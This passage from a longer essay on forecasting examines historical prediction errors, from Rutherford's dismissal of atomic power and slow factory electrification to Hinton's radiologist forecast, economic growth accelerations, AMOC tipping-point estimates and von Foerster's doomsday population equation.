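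This argument is strongest when a technology depends on one missing idea. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who had discovered the atomic nucleus, reviewed 25 years of work on turning one element into another. According to *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report in *Nature*, he warned that hopes of getting power this way were "the merest moonshine". Accounts of his exact words differ on whether he was speaking only of the knowledge and equipment of the time or doubted that it would ever be possible.

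The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the talk in London and soon thought of a way round the problem. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates the idea to the next day, though historians dispute the timing. Physicists were splitting nuclei by firing protons at them, which takes a lot of energy because nuclei repel protons. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more, then four, then eight, and in a large enough lump of the element the process would keep itself going.

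Rutherford's forecast failed at this step because he assumed that each reaction would have to be triggered separately from outside, although he knew about neutrons and expected them to be a powerful research tool.

Szilard had the right idea but could not have given a date either, because he didn't know of any element that could sustain a chain reaction. He suspected beryllium, partly because of a wrong published figure for the mass of helium, but beryllium cannot sustain one. Chemists in Berlin discovered in late 1938 that uranium nuclei split, and the first working chain reaction followed on 2 December 1942. The American Nuclear Society's remark that the concept worked the first time anyone tried it is true of uranium, but makes the outcome look more foreseeable than it was. In 1933, a physicist who fully accepted Szilard's reasoning would have had no good grounds for predicting a chain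 reaction in 1942 rather than in 1960 or never.

### Electric motors in steam-age factories

Electric motors required no such discovery, and they still took about forty years to transform American factories. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that manufacturers probably first used them to drive machinery in 1883. In 1899, motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving factory machines, and only 3% of homes had electric light (David, 1990). Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50%. By 1929 the motors' share was about 78%.

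Much of the delay came from the way factories were built. A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned steel shafts running the length of each floor under the ceiling. Belts connected the shafts to the machines, which therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

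The first firms to electrify mostly replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts that drove the machines. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but its workers did the same work in the same layout. Manufacturers gained more when they gave each machine, or small group of machines, its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order the work required and stop one without stopping the rest. Rearranging them often required a new building, so an owner with a sound factory and a working engine had little reason to make the change quickly.

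Devine's figures show that output per hour in manufacturing rose by 28% in the twenty years to 1919, then by 72% in the next ten. Other things also changed after the First World War, so electricity can't explain all of the faster growth. But productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major groups of manufacturing industries, as one would expect if the cause was something they all used.

David notes that by 1900 farsighted engineers had foreseen profound changes to factories, shops and homes. They were right, but anyone who expected those changes as soon as good motors were on sale would have been about twenty years too early.

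Productivity statistics can make a delay like this look worse than it is. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* that a new general-purpose technology requires investment in things statisticians measure badly, such as new ways of working and trained staff. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of output, and it moves ten of them to redesigning its processes. Official figures show 100 workers and 90 units, so measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the ten are producing something valuable. When the redesign is finished, the ten return to production and the 100 workers make 115 units. Measured productivity rises by 28%, and the statistics count the whole rise as greater efficiency, although part of it is the return on an investment that nobody counted.

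Official figures therefore understate productivity growth in a technology's early years and overstate it later. A graph of the measured figures dips and then climbs, like a J. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that correcting this error for computer hardware and software would raise American productivity at the end of 2017 to 15.9% above the official level.

The J-curve explains why a poor start doesn't rule out a later boom, but it gives no date for the upturn. A forecaster could also use it to excuse almost any disappointment, because statisticians would see weak productivity growth both in the few years before a boom and if firms were wasting their money.

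### Reactors and airliners that worked

Rutherford was too pessimistic about atomic energy, since reactors were supplying electricity by the mid-1950s. Forty years after his forecast, in the early 1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but the actual number was 104.

Part of the error came from slower growth in electricity use. American use had been growing by about 7% a year, a rate that would have multiplied it by six between 1973 and 2000, but it only doubled. This accounts for a factor of roughly three in a forecast that was almost ten times too high. The remaining factor of three came from causes including construction costs far above what experts had expected, stricter safety rules, and public opposition, which grew after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

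Supersonic airliners had a similar history. Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in 1962, it first flew in 1969, and it began carrying paying passengers in 1976. Airlines had taken options on more than seventy of them, but only 14 entered airline service. Concorde burned a lot of fuel, which became expensive in the 1970s, and its sonic boom led the United States to ban civil supersonic flights over land in 1973. Someone who predicted in 1962 that people would be flying faster than sound by the mid-1970s would have been right, but could still have been badly wrong about how many people would do so.

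The engineering forecasts for both technologies were good. The forecasts of how widely people would use them failed because use depended on oil prices, household demand and voters' tolerance of noise and risk, which engineers understand no better than anyone else.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems, would outperform radiologists within five years. Ten years later, radiologists are still in demand (Jones, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*). American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and the average radiologist earned $520,000, 48% more than in 2015 (Mousa, *AI isn't replacing radiologists*).

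In the interview *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (June 2026), Hinton gave two reasons for his mistake. He said that demand for health care is elastic, so doctors order more scans when interpreting them becomes cheaper. He also said that he had misunderstood the job, because he had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who disliked dealing with people and spent all his time reading scans.

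A 2012 study that Mousa cites followed radiologists in three hospitals and found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising examinations, advising other doctors, teaching and so on. (One of Mousa's readers objected that many radiologists now work from home and do little except read scans, so the average may be higher today.)

These two reasons reinforce each other. Suppose AI did all the reading, and the other 64% of the work grew in line with the number of scans. Each scan would then take 36% less of a radiologist's time, so hospitals would need as many radiologists as before if the number of scans rose by 56%. An increase that large has happened before. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, one hospital's radiologists became 27% more productive with ordinary X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans. Between 2000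 and 2008, the number of scans per insured American rose by 60%.

Hinton's explanation is probably incomplete, however. It would account for the result if AI had already taken over most of the reading, but a 2024 investigation estimated that only 48% of radiologists used AI at all. Caseloads did rise 25% between 2018 and early 2025, and Fortune (2026) partly credits AI, but an ageing population would also need more scans.

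Mousa puts more weight on two obstacles that Hinton did not mention. AI models have often been much less accurate outside the hospital that supplied their training data, by as much as 20 percentage points. Regulators demand far more evidence for software that works without a doctor, and malpractice insurers often refuse to cover it. The head of New York's public hospitals has said that AI could already replace a great many radiologists, which would mean that the law is now a bigger obstacle than the technology. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* disputes his claim.

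Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually and describes himself as "way early". In 2025 he said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and that he had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. Even this narrower forecast had not come true by 2021, but it contained some truth about what AI would be able to do. El Espectador's *La IA no sustituirá a los radiólogos, pero cambiará drásticamente su trabajo* credits him with foreseeing software that matches or beats radiologists at reading some images. About three quarters of the 1,400 AI medical devices that American regulators had authorised by early 2026 were for radiology.

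### Five steps at 80%

Hinton's forecast needed several things to happen by 2021. AI had to read scans as well as radiologists in tests, and then do the same in ordinary hospitals. Regulators had to let it work without a doctor, insurers had to cover it, and hospitals had to respond by employing fewer radiologists. Suppose someone in 2016 had given each of these five steps an 80% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance of all five is

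0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

Even when each step is likely, the chance that all of them happen can be low, as with the four claims in a forecast like Simon's. Here, the odds are two to one against all the steps happening.

The steps are probably not independent. Software that works well in ordinary hospitals is easier to approve and insure, so success at one step raises the chance of success at the next. If the steps always succeeded or failed together, the chance of all of them succeeding would be 80%. The true chance lies between 80% and the figure for independent steps.

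A chain like this describes only one route to a technology, and there may be several. Szilard's idea remained viable after beryllium failed because only one element had to work, and 91 others were known. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds follows the same formula as the chance of an event within several years, with routes in place of years. If each route has a 33% chance, two routes give 55% and three give 70%. But routes often share a step. If one of the five steps is a regulatory approval that all three routes depend on, the chance is 0.8 × [1 − (1 − 0.8⁴)³], or about 64%. Adding more routes can't raise it above 80%, the chance of approval.

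A long chain of required steps is a good reason to doubt a detailed story about the future, but a weaker reason to doubt a broad claim, such as that electricity will become much cheaper, because a broad claim could come true in many different ways.

### Forecasts that people act on

People also change their plans in response to forecasts. McDonough suggests that Karl Marx helped defeat his own prediction of a workers' revolution, because capitalists could study his account of capitalism's weaknesses and reform the system in time. This may be true, but it is hard to show that employers and governments acted because of Marx rather than strikes and elections. Rutherford's remark more clearly influenced someone, since it started Szilard thinking. But other people discovered that uranium splits, so Rutherford's forecast would probably have failed anyway.

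Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. Chip makers treated Moore's law as a timetable and planned their research to keep up with it, which is partly why it held for so long.

A forecaster can sometimes allow for these reactions. Let f(p) be the chance of an event once the forecaster has publicly given it probability p. The forecast is well calibrated only if f(p) = p. Suppose a shortage of some kind of doctor has an 80% chance if nobody predicts one. Suppose also that every ten percentage points of announced probability persuade enough students to enter the field to lower that chance by five points. Then f(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p, and the only forecast that stays correct after people hear it is about 53%.

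Self-fulfilling forecasts can be worse. A technology might have a 90% chance of arriving if investors fund it and a 10% chance if they don't, and investors might fund it only when a trusted forecaster puts the chance above 50%. Forecasts of 90% and 10% would then both be perfectly calibrated.

Both examples assume that the forecaster knows how people will react. That assumption is sometimes reasonable for next year's students, but much less so for investors and governments in 2046. Hinton's advice shows how unpredictable the reaction can be. It became famous, and nine years later the training programmes offered more places than ever.

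### The short run and the long run

A popular saying, usually credited to the futurist Roy Amara, is that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Forecasters could correct for this pattern if it were reliable, but the saying has a mixed record in these cases and in solar power.

| Forecast | Result | Does the saying fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Rutherford, 1933: no useful power from atoms | Chain reaction nine years later | No: he underestimated the short run |
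| Engineers around 1900: electricity will transform factories | Largely true by the late 1920s | Partly: change was slow, but they had foreseen it |
| Atomic Energy Commission, early 1970s: 1,000 reactors by 2000 | 104 | No: it overestimated the long run |
| Airlines' early options on Concorde | 14 in service, all retired by 2003 | No: they overestimated both |
| Hinton, 2016: AI beats radiologists within five years | Radiologists still in demand after ten | Yes for the short run; the long run is open |
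| Modellers around 2010: solar costs fall 2.6% a year | They fell 15% a year for ten years | No: they underestimated the short run |

These are well-known cases rather than a fair sample. The saying is hard to test because the short run has no set length, so a believer can count any disappointment as part of it and keep waiting for the long run. People also mostly apply the saying to technologies that eventually succeeded, such as electricity, which makes its second half look truer than it is.

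Muehlhauser offers a more specific pattern in an online post, *Futurism's Track Record*. His impression is that educated opinion nearly always badly underestimates what will become technically possible, while futurists judge what is possible much better but often expect it too soon. He also thinks nobody is good at predicting which inventions will make commercial sense or how they will change society. He had not done a systematic survey, and he judged technologies that remain unproven partly by whether expert opinion was moving in their favour. Still, his version explains more of the table, because it separates people who doubt that something can be done, such as Rutherford, from people who are trying to predict when it will happen, such as Hinton. The reactor and Concorde forecasts failed because they misjudged what would make commercial sense.

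Using the saying to correct forecasts could make them worse. An energy planner who applied it to the Atomic Energy Commission's forecasts in the early 1970s would have lowered the figure for 1980 and raised the one for 2000, which was already almost ten times too high.

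## Why economic models miss the start of a rapid change

The reactor and airliner forecasts were wrong about single industries, but a rapid economic transition would change a whole economy. If anyone can predict when such a transition will start, economists should be able to, because they have decades of yearly figures on more than a hundred economies. Their record is therefore a good test of the third premise, that the start of a rapid transition is among the hardest things to predict.

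### What counts as a rapid transition

Testing for a "lasting jump" requires a numerical definition. One workable rule is that annual growth in income per person must rise by at least two percentage points, or new methods must take over at least half of production. Most of the change must happen within ten years, and it must then last for at least another ten and take income above its previous peak. These thresholds are arbitrary, but they distinguish a transition from several similar-looking changes.

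| Change | Large? | Within ten years? | Lasting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | Often | Yes | No |
| Recovery from a war or slump | Often | Yes | No: growth slows once the economy regains lost ground |
| Slow structural shift, such as from farming to services | Yes | No | Yes |
| Britain's Industrial Revolution | Eventually | No | Yes |
| South Korea from 1962 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Britain's economy grew too slowly in the early nineteenth century to count as a case of rapid change. In the 1980s economic historians, notably Nicholas Crafts, lowered the estimate of British output growth between 1801 and 1831 from about 3% a year to about 2%. The population was growing by nearly 1.5% a year, so income per person rose by only about half a percent a year.

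An economy can keep growing slowly even while one industry grows very quickly. Suppose a new industry makes up 2% of output and grows by 10% a year, while everything else grows by 0.5%. The whole economy then grows by 0.7%. Twenty years later the new industry makes up 11% of output and the economy grows by about 1.5%, although neither part's growth rate has changed. British cotton mills, for example, used several times as much raw cotton in 1800 as in 1780, but they were a small part of the economy.

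Several East Asian economies pass the test more easily. Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2004), in *Growth Accelerations*, compared growth in income per person before and after each country's turning point. South Korea's rose from 0.6% to 6.9% a year after 1962, Taiwan's from 3.3% to 7.1% after 1961, and China's from 1.7% to 6.7% after 1978. Japan's rose from 5.8% to 9.0% after 1958, but it is an awkward case because some of the earlier growth was recovery from the war.

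Even with hindsight, the dates are uncertain. When Hausmann and colleagues applied the same method to the World Bank's figures, South Korea's turning point moved from 1962 to 1967 and China's from 1978 to 1981. These countries were also catching up with richer ones, so a forecaster could at least look at an existing industrial economy, which nobody in eighteenth-century Britain could do.

### Why Smith, Malthus and Ricardo expected growth to end

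Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in March 1776, the same month that one of James Watt's first commercial steam engines began operating at a colliery. Smith expected every country to reach a limit set by its soil, climate and position, after which wages and profits would both be low. China seemed to him to have stopped growing long before. The Dutch were rich but earned low profits because, Smith thought, a lot of capital was competing for the same opportunities.

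Thomas Malthus gave a more mechanical reason in 1798. Population could double every 25 years, as it had in North America, while food production could rise by at most a fixed amount in the same time. After a century, there would be 16 times as many people but only five times as much food. David Ricardo argued in 1817 that a growing population would push farmers onto worse land. Grain would cost more, so employers would have to pay higher wages and landlords could charge higher rents, until profits were too low to make investing worthwhile.

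They had good reasons, given their evidence. The price of wheat in England more than doubled between 1790 and 1812, as the population grew and war disrupted trade. Earlier periods of prosperity, including the Dutch one, had faded. Nobody published yearly figures for national income, and growth of half a percent a year is hard to notice through two decades of war and bad harvests.

Ricardo accepted that better machines and farming methods would delay the end of growth. He had little reason to expect these improvements to keep outpacing population growth, but they did. Britain's population more than tripled in the nineteenth century while income per person rose, partly because railways and steamships brought in cheap food from overseas.

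Malthus was arguing against William Godwin, who expected human improvement to continue without limit. Godwin turned out to be closer to the truth about living standards, but he also speculated that people might one day stop dying. A careful reader in 1798 would have had little reason to trust him over Malthus. The economists' mistake was mostly to assume that past limits would continue to hold.

### Forecasts that return to an old average

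Modern economic models often contain a similar assumption, in the form of a long-run average. The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry built a general account of forecast failure around it. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) explain in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* that a model can be wrong in many ways and still forecast tolerably. If a modeller leaves out interest rates, for instance, the forecasts will be less precise but still about right on average, as long as the economy behaves as it did before. Serious failure usually comes from a structural break, above all from a "location shift", in which the long-run average moves.

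Consider a simple model of growth:

forecast for h years ahead = μ + ρʰ(g − μ)

Here g is the latest growth rate, μ is the long-run average, and ρ is the share of any departure from the average that carries over into the next year. Suppose μ is 2% and ρ is 0.5. At the start of year 1, the economy's true average jumps to 6%, but the model still uses 2%. The table leaves out random ups and downs.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
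|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual growth | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Forecast made at the end of year 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Forecast made at the end of year 1 | | 4% | 3% | 2.5% | 2.25% |
| Forecast made at the end of year 2 | | | 4% | 3% | 2.5% |
| Forecast made at the end of year 3 | | | | 4% | 3% |

Every forecast is too low, and each new one bends back towards 2% however many times the model has already missed. On a graph, each forecast branches off below the line of actual growth. Because the errors compound, income after twenty years of 6% growth is 2.2 times as high as the year-0 forecast implied. In Britain's case, a forecaster who missed a rise in growth from 0.5% to 1% would have been only about 10% too low after twenty years.

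Re-estimating the average from all the available data barely helps. After fifty years of 2% growth and five of 6%, the average is only 2.4%. A forecaster can do better by predicting that growth will be the same as last year. In this example, that forecast is wrong in the first year of 6% growth and right after that.

Repeating last year's figure is less accurate in ordinary times. If growth varies independently around a fixed average with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the typical error is 4.2 points for someone who repeats last year's figure and 3 for someone who forecasts the average. If the jump to 6% is only a one-year boom, repeating it gives an error of 4 points the next year, compared with 2 for the original model. Forecasters therefore have to judge whether the average has changed, which is what they wanted to learn from the model.

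With the same amount of noise, three years of data would usually be enough to make a jump from 2% to 6% stand out from chance, while a rise from 2% to 3% would take about 36 years. Both figures assume that the forecaster knows the old average exactly and uses a threshold of two standard errors. Even after three good years, the forecaster would know only that growth had been unusually high, not whether it would last.

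Hendry and Mizon (2012) applied this account to the 2008 financial crisis. Most central banks used large models of the economy, but almost none of these forecast the crisis or the recession that followed. Forecasting methods that adapt quickly can limit errors after a break, but they do not predict the break itself, so they do not help forecast the start of a transition.

### Eighty-three growth accelerations

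Hausmann and colleagues tested whether a forecaster could see a break coming by watching for its causes, using data on 110 countries between 1957 and 1992. They counted a growth acceleration when income per person grew by at least 3.5% a year for eight years, grew at least two percentage points faster than before, and ended above its previous peak. They found 83 accelerations, in which growth rose by an average of 4.7 percentage points.

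Accelerations were fairly common. A typical country had a 2.7% chance of starting one in any year, or about 24% over a decade and 42% over two decades if the annual chance stays the same. The count depends on the definition, though. Requiring only five years of fast growth raises it to 125, and requiring ten lowers it to 37.

Many of these episodes were not rapid transitions. The list includes the United States in 1961 and Britain in 1982, and much of the growth soon faded. Hausmann and colleagues could follow 69 of the accelerations for roughly another decade. In 37 of them, income per person kept growing by at least 2% a year. In 16 it grew more slowly, and in the other 16 it fell. Someone who spotted an acceleration as it began and predicted that it would last would have been right only about half the time.

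Hausmann and colleagues used export prices, political change and economic reform to estimate the chance that a growth acceleration was starting. A sharp improvement in the prices of a country's exports relative to its imports raised the chance by 4.4 percentage points, and a change of political regime raised it by 5.3. But in the cases where an acceleration was starting, the model's average estimate was only 10.1%, compared with 6.6% overall. The model was fitted to the same episodes and allowed a three-year window around each start, so a forecaster working at the time would probably have done worse.

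Economic reform was a particularly poor predictor of accelerations. More than 85% of them began without any recent economic liberalisation, and only 18% of liberalisations led to an acceleration. Reform was a somewhat better predictor of the accelerations that lasted.

Other researchers have questioned even these weak patterns. Xu (2011), in *Good Estimation or Good Luck?*, repeated the analysis and argued that the results were fragile when the sample or the measures changed. Hausmann and colleagues found that investment rose by about 16% around the start of an acceleration, but Jones and Olken, in *The Anatomy of Start-Stop Growth*, concluded that investment played a negligible role and that expanding trade mattered more. These findings conflict on which indicator a forecaster should watch.

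Accelerations may still be predictable in principle. The variables were crude, and an official in Seoul in 1961 may have known things about South Korea that are not in any international dataset. But even if such an official had predicted correctly, it could have been luck.

### How little past growth reveals

Another approach is to assume that countries already growing quickly will continue to do so. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, found that this works badly. Differences in growth between countries in one decade explained only 6% to 13% of the differences in the next. Countries' growth in the 1970s had essentially no relationship to their growth in the 2000s.

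When a country grows unusually fast, its growth rate tends to fall back towards the world average, which was about 2% a year. On average, only about a third of the gap between a country's growth rate and the world average lasts into the next decade. Forecasters tend to assume that more of it will. In the International Monetary Fund's forecasts for 2014–2018, nearly half of the gap remained, compared with about a quarter over similar periods in the past.

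Many famous forecasting errors came from assuming that fast growth would continue. Paul Samuelson's 1961 economics textbook gave the Soviet Union a substantial chance of overtaking the American economy by the 1980s. In the late 1980s, many people expected Japan to keep outcompeting everyone else. In 2014, Pritchett and Summers suggested that growth in China's income per person, which had recently been nearly 10% a year, would slow to about 5% a year over the next decade. Official figures put it between 5% and 6%, close to their forecast.

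The same rule would have failed badly for South Korea in 1962. Past growth was 0.6% a year, and if a third of its gap from the 2% average carries over, the forecast is about 1.5% a year. Actual growth was 6.9%. Forecasting a return to the average works for most countries because most fast growth ends, but it fails in the rare cases where the average itself has moved.

Suppose a country has grown by 6% a year for several years, and a forecaster thinks growth is equally likely to stay at 6% or fall back to 2%. Over twenty years, income would multiply by 3.2 in the first case and by 1.5 in the second. The average forecast, 4% growth, would multiply income by 2.2, which the forecaster doesn't expect in either case. Giving only the average would hide the two outcomes the forecaster does expect.

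Long-range extrapolation can be very accurate when no lasting break in growth occurs. Projecting Denmark's 1910 income forward a century at its growth rate around that time gives its 2010 income to within about 1%. Pritchett and Summers point out that Denmark was growing at close to the average rate, so assuming that its growth rate would continue gave almost the same forecast as assuming that it would return to the average.

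### Recessions a year ahead

In *The Arcane Art of Predicting Recessions*, Loungani (2000) called the record of failure to predict recessions "virtually unblemished". Recessions ought to be easier to forecast than transitions, because they are common, economists study them constantly, and forecasts usually cover only the next year or so.

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) later confirmed this with more data. It examined 153 recessions in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014, counting any year in which output fell. By April of the year before the recession, the average private forecast had predicted a fall in only five cases. By October of the recession year, it had done so in 118. The IMF's forecasts were about equally poor. Forecasters also underestimated growth in booms, and were still about 1.5 percentage points too low in December of the boom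 year.

This is slightly unfair to the forecasters, because only 12% of the years in the sample were recession years. Someone who gave every country a well-calibrated 12% chance of recession would never publish a central forecast of falling output, and so would "miss" every recession. An and colleagues scored central forecasts rather than probabilities, so their results cannot show whether forecasters understood the risk. The slow revisions are harder to excuse, because forecasts kept moving in the same direction for months as bad news came in. An and colleagues suggest that forecasters may lack information, or may fear that a false alarm would hurt their reputation more than a correct call would help it.

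Missing a recession also causes a smaller error in a long-range forecast than missing a transition, since growth usually returns to something like its old average after a recession. If a forecaster keeps expecting that return after a transition, the error grows every year.

### Whether early warning signs help

Climate scientists have looked for general signs that a system is about to change abruptly. Such a system is like a marble in a bowl that is slowly becoming shallower. After each nudge, the marble rolls further from the centre and takes longer to return. Scientists call this slower recovery critical slowing down. In a long series of measurements, it appears as greater variance and higher autocorrelation, meaning that each value more closely resembles the one before it.

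Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, used two warning signs of a tipping point to estimate when the circulation would collapse. The circulation (AMOC) carries warm water north through the Atlantic. Continuous direct measurements began only in 2004, so they used sea surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 as a stand-in. Both warning signs had increased over that period. They fitted a standard equation for a system approaching a tipping point, assumed that the pressure on the circulation would keep rising steadily, and concluded with 95% confidence that it would collapse between 2037 and 2109.

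Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested the method on 10,000 simulated records from a system that cannot tip. The method gave a date for every record because it assumes that a tipping point exists. When they applied it to other temperature datasets and other stand-ins for the circulation, some of the dates fell after the year 4700. When they allowed for uncertainty in the data, the dates ranged from 2050 to never.

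Part of the problem is that ships recorded few temperatures in the nineteenth century, and the usual ways of filling the gaps smooth the early data. Variance can then seem to rise simply because the records improved. Ben-Yami and colleagues still think the warning signs can show that the circulation has become less stable, which requires fewer assumptions than predicting a date.

Scientists also disagree about whether the Atlantic overturning circulation will collapse. *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes* (Baker, Bell and colleagues, 2025) found no complete collapse in 34 climate models, even under extreme conditions. In a model used in *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the circulation became very weak but recovered when the climate cooled. *Reconciled warning signals in observations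 and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025), however, argues that such models overestimate the circulation's stability and that it could tip much earlier than they suggest.

Economists could test any proposed warning sign on dozens of past accelerations, and on the many years without one. Climate scientists, by contrast, cannot check their methods on earlier collapses caused by human activity, because none has happened (Lohmann, 2026, *Predicting tipping points*).

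Economies are probably harder in other respects. Critical slowing down appears when gradual pressure weakens the forces that hold a system in place. An invention or a new government may be more like a sudden shove, which can knock the marble out of a deep bowl with no warning. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen had about 1,800 monthly values covering 150 years, while many countries have fewer than eighty yearly figures for national income. Statisticians have also changed how they measure income, which could create false warning signs, as the patchy ocean records did. Even a real loss of stability would not show whether growth was about to rise or collapse. Lohmann makes a similar point about climate systems that could settle into more than one new state.

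A warning sign specific to one mechanism may be more useful than a general statistical one. In *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, van Westen and Dijkstra (2026) simulated a collapse of the Atlantic circulation and found that the Gulf Stream jumped 219 kilometres north a few decades beforehand. Raw cotton use might have been an equivalent sign in Britain's economy, since it rose sharply long before national income did. But an observer in 1800 would have had to know that cotton mattered more than canals, which were also expanding quickly, and still could not have told whether faster growth was ten or fifty years away.

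## What thousands of years of growth can say about the next acceleration

An observer in 1800 had only a few decades of useful growth figures. Since 1960, several researchers have used figures covering thousands of years, hoping to predict from the shape of the whole curve when growth will next speed up.

### An infinite population in 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, tried this with population. In most species crowding slows growth, because animals compete for food and space. The three researchers, who worked in a department of electrical engineering, suspected that people are different. People can communicate, so a larger population may cooperate better and protect itself better from nature. They therefore assumed that population grows faster the larger it is:

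dN/dt = cN^(1+a)

Here N is the population, c and a are positive constants, and the growth rate is cN^a. If a were zero, this would be ordinary exponential growth, which doubles at regular intervals and never becomes infinite. If a is above zero, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. The date comes from following N^(−a), which falls by the same amount, ac, every year. N is infinite when N^(−a) reaches zero, and the number of years left is

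1 / (a × current growth rate)

With a = 1 and growth of 2% a year, for example, infinity is fifty years away.

Von Foerster and colleagues fitted the equation to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They found that a was about 1.01 and that the population would become infinite in late 2026, give or take 5.5 years. They chose Friday 13 November as the exact date, evidently as a joke. Science News' *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960) sensationalised the result.

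The table compares their curve with the population figures that Roodman (2020) collected in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*.

| Year | Population on the curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Yearly growth to the next row, curve | Yearly growth to the next row, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9% | 1.8% |
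| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 4.6% | 1.2% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 | 8.4% | 1.1% |
| 2019 | 23.2 | 7.6 | | |

At first the population grew even faster than the curve. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, still found it ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the date. But the growth rate had peaked at 2.1% in 1968, according to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). In 1990 the forecast was less than 5% below the actual population, so someone checking it then would probably have judged it a success, although the feedback it relied on had been failing for about twenty years.

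The forecast failed because births per woman halved between the early 1950s and the late 2010s. Von Foerster and colleagues had thought that a fall this large would require a deliberate control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat", and that establishing one would be extraordinarily difficult. The world had roughly eight billion people on 13 November 2026.

The margin of 5.5 years was far too small because it covered only how precisely the data fixed the date if the curve continued, not the chance that the curve would stop applying. One sign that the curve might not always apply was that the formula puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Von Foerster and colleagues noted this themselves and explained that their assumption about communication loses its meaning so far back.

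### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained the feedback economically. He assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone can use every invention. Doubling the population therefore doubles the rate at which technology improves. If A is the level of technology and p is the population, A grows at the rate gp, where g measures how inventive each person is.

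He also assumed, like Malthus, that population rises until income per person is back at subsistence. Because land is fixed, output is Ap^α, with α below 1, and income per person is Ap^(α−1). To keep that constant, population must grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. If α is two thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people. Putting the two assumptions together gives

population growth rate = [g/(1 − α)] × p

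which is von Foerster's equation with a = 1.

Kremer tested this on 37 estimates of world population going back a million years. Each additional billion people was associated with population growth about half a percentage point faster, and in his simplest test, population size explained 92% of the variation in growth rates.

Kremer also found a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have been more advanced when Europeans arrived. By 1500 the Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.03. Tasmania's density was similar to Australia's, but its people lacked several mainland tools, including the boomerang and the spear-thrower. He calculates that if population made no difference, the regions'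 ranking by technology would have matched their ranking by land area one time in 24.

That is suggestive, but the sample is only four regions. Larger regions also had more species to domesticate, which could have produced the same order even if population had no effect on invention. And when Kremer used his equation to predict densities, his figure for the Americas was about a sixth of the actual one.

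The population data are a bigger problem. Kremer's figures before 10,000 BC come from a 1960 article by Edward Deevey, who multiplied the area people inhabited by a likely population density for hunter-gatherers, so growth in those figures may show only that people spread to new continents. Most later figures come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote, as Roodman quotes them, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." One set of published error margins is ±75% for the year 1 and ±100% for 10,000 BC.

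Kremer got similar results from three other datasets, but agreement between such datasets is weak evidence because their compilers borrow from one another. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), Angus Maddison's widely used estimates draw heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the period before 1500. Kremer's better defence is that random errors would work against his finding. If a population estimate is too low, growth over the next period will look too high, so small populations will seem to grow quickly, whereas Kremer found that they grew slowly.

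Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, tested whether growth rates rise in proportion to size, and rejected the idea. Roodman replied that proportionality doesn't matter much, because any value of *a* above zero eventually produces an infinite result. He is right about the mathematics, but a smaller *a* gives a later date for the same growth rate, so the dispute matters a great deal for predicting dates.

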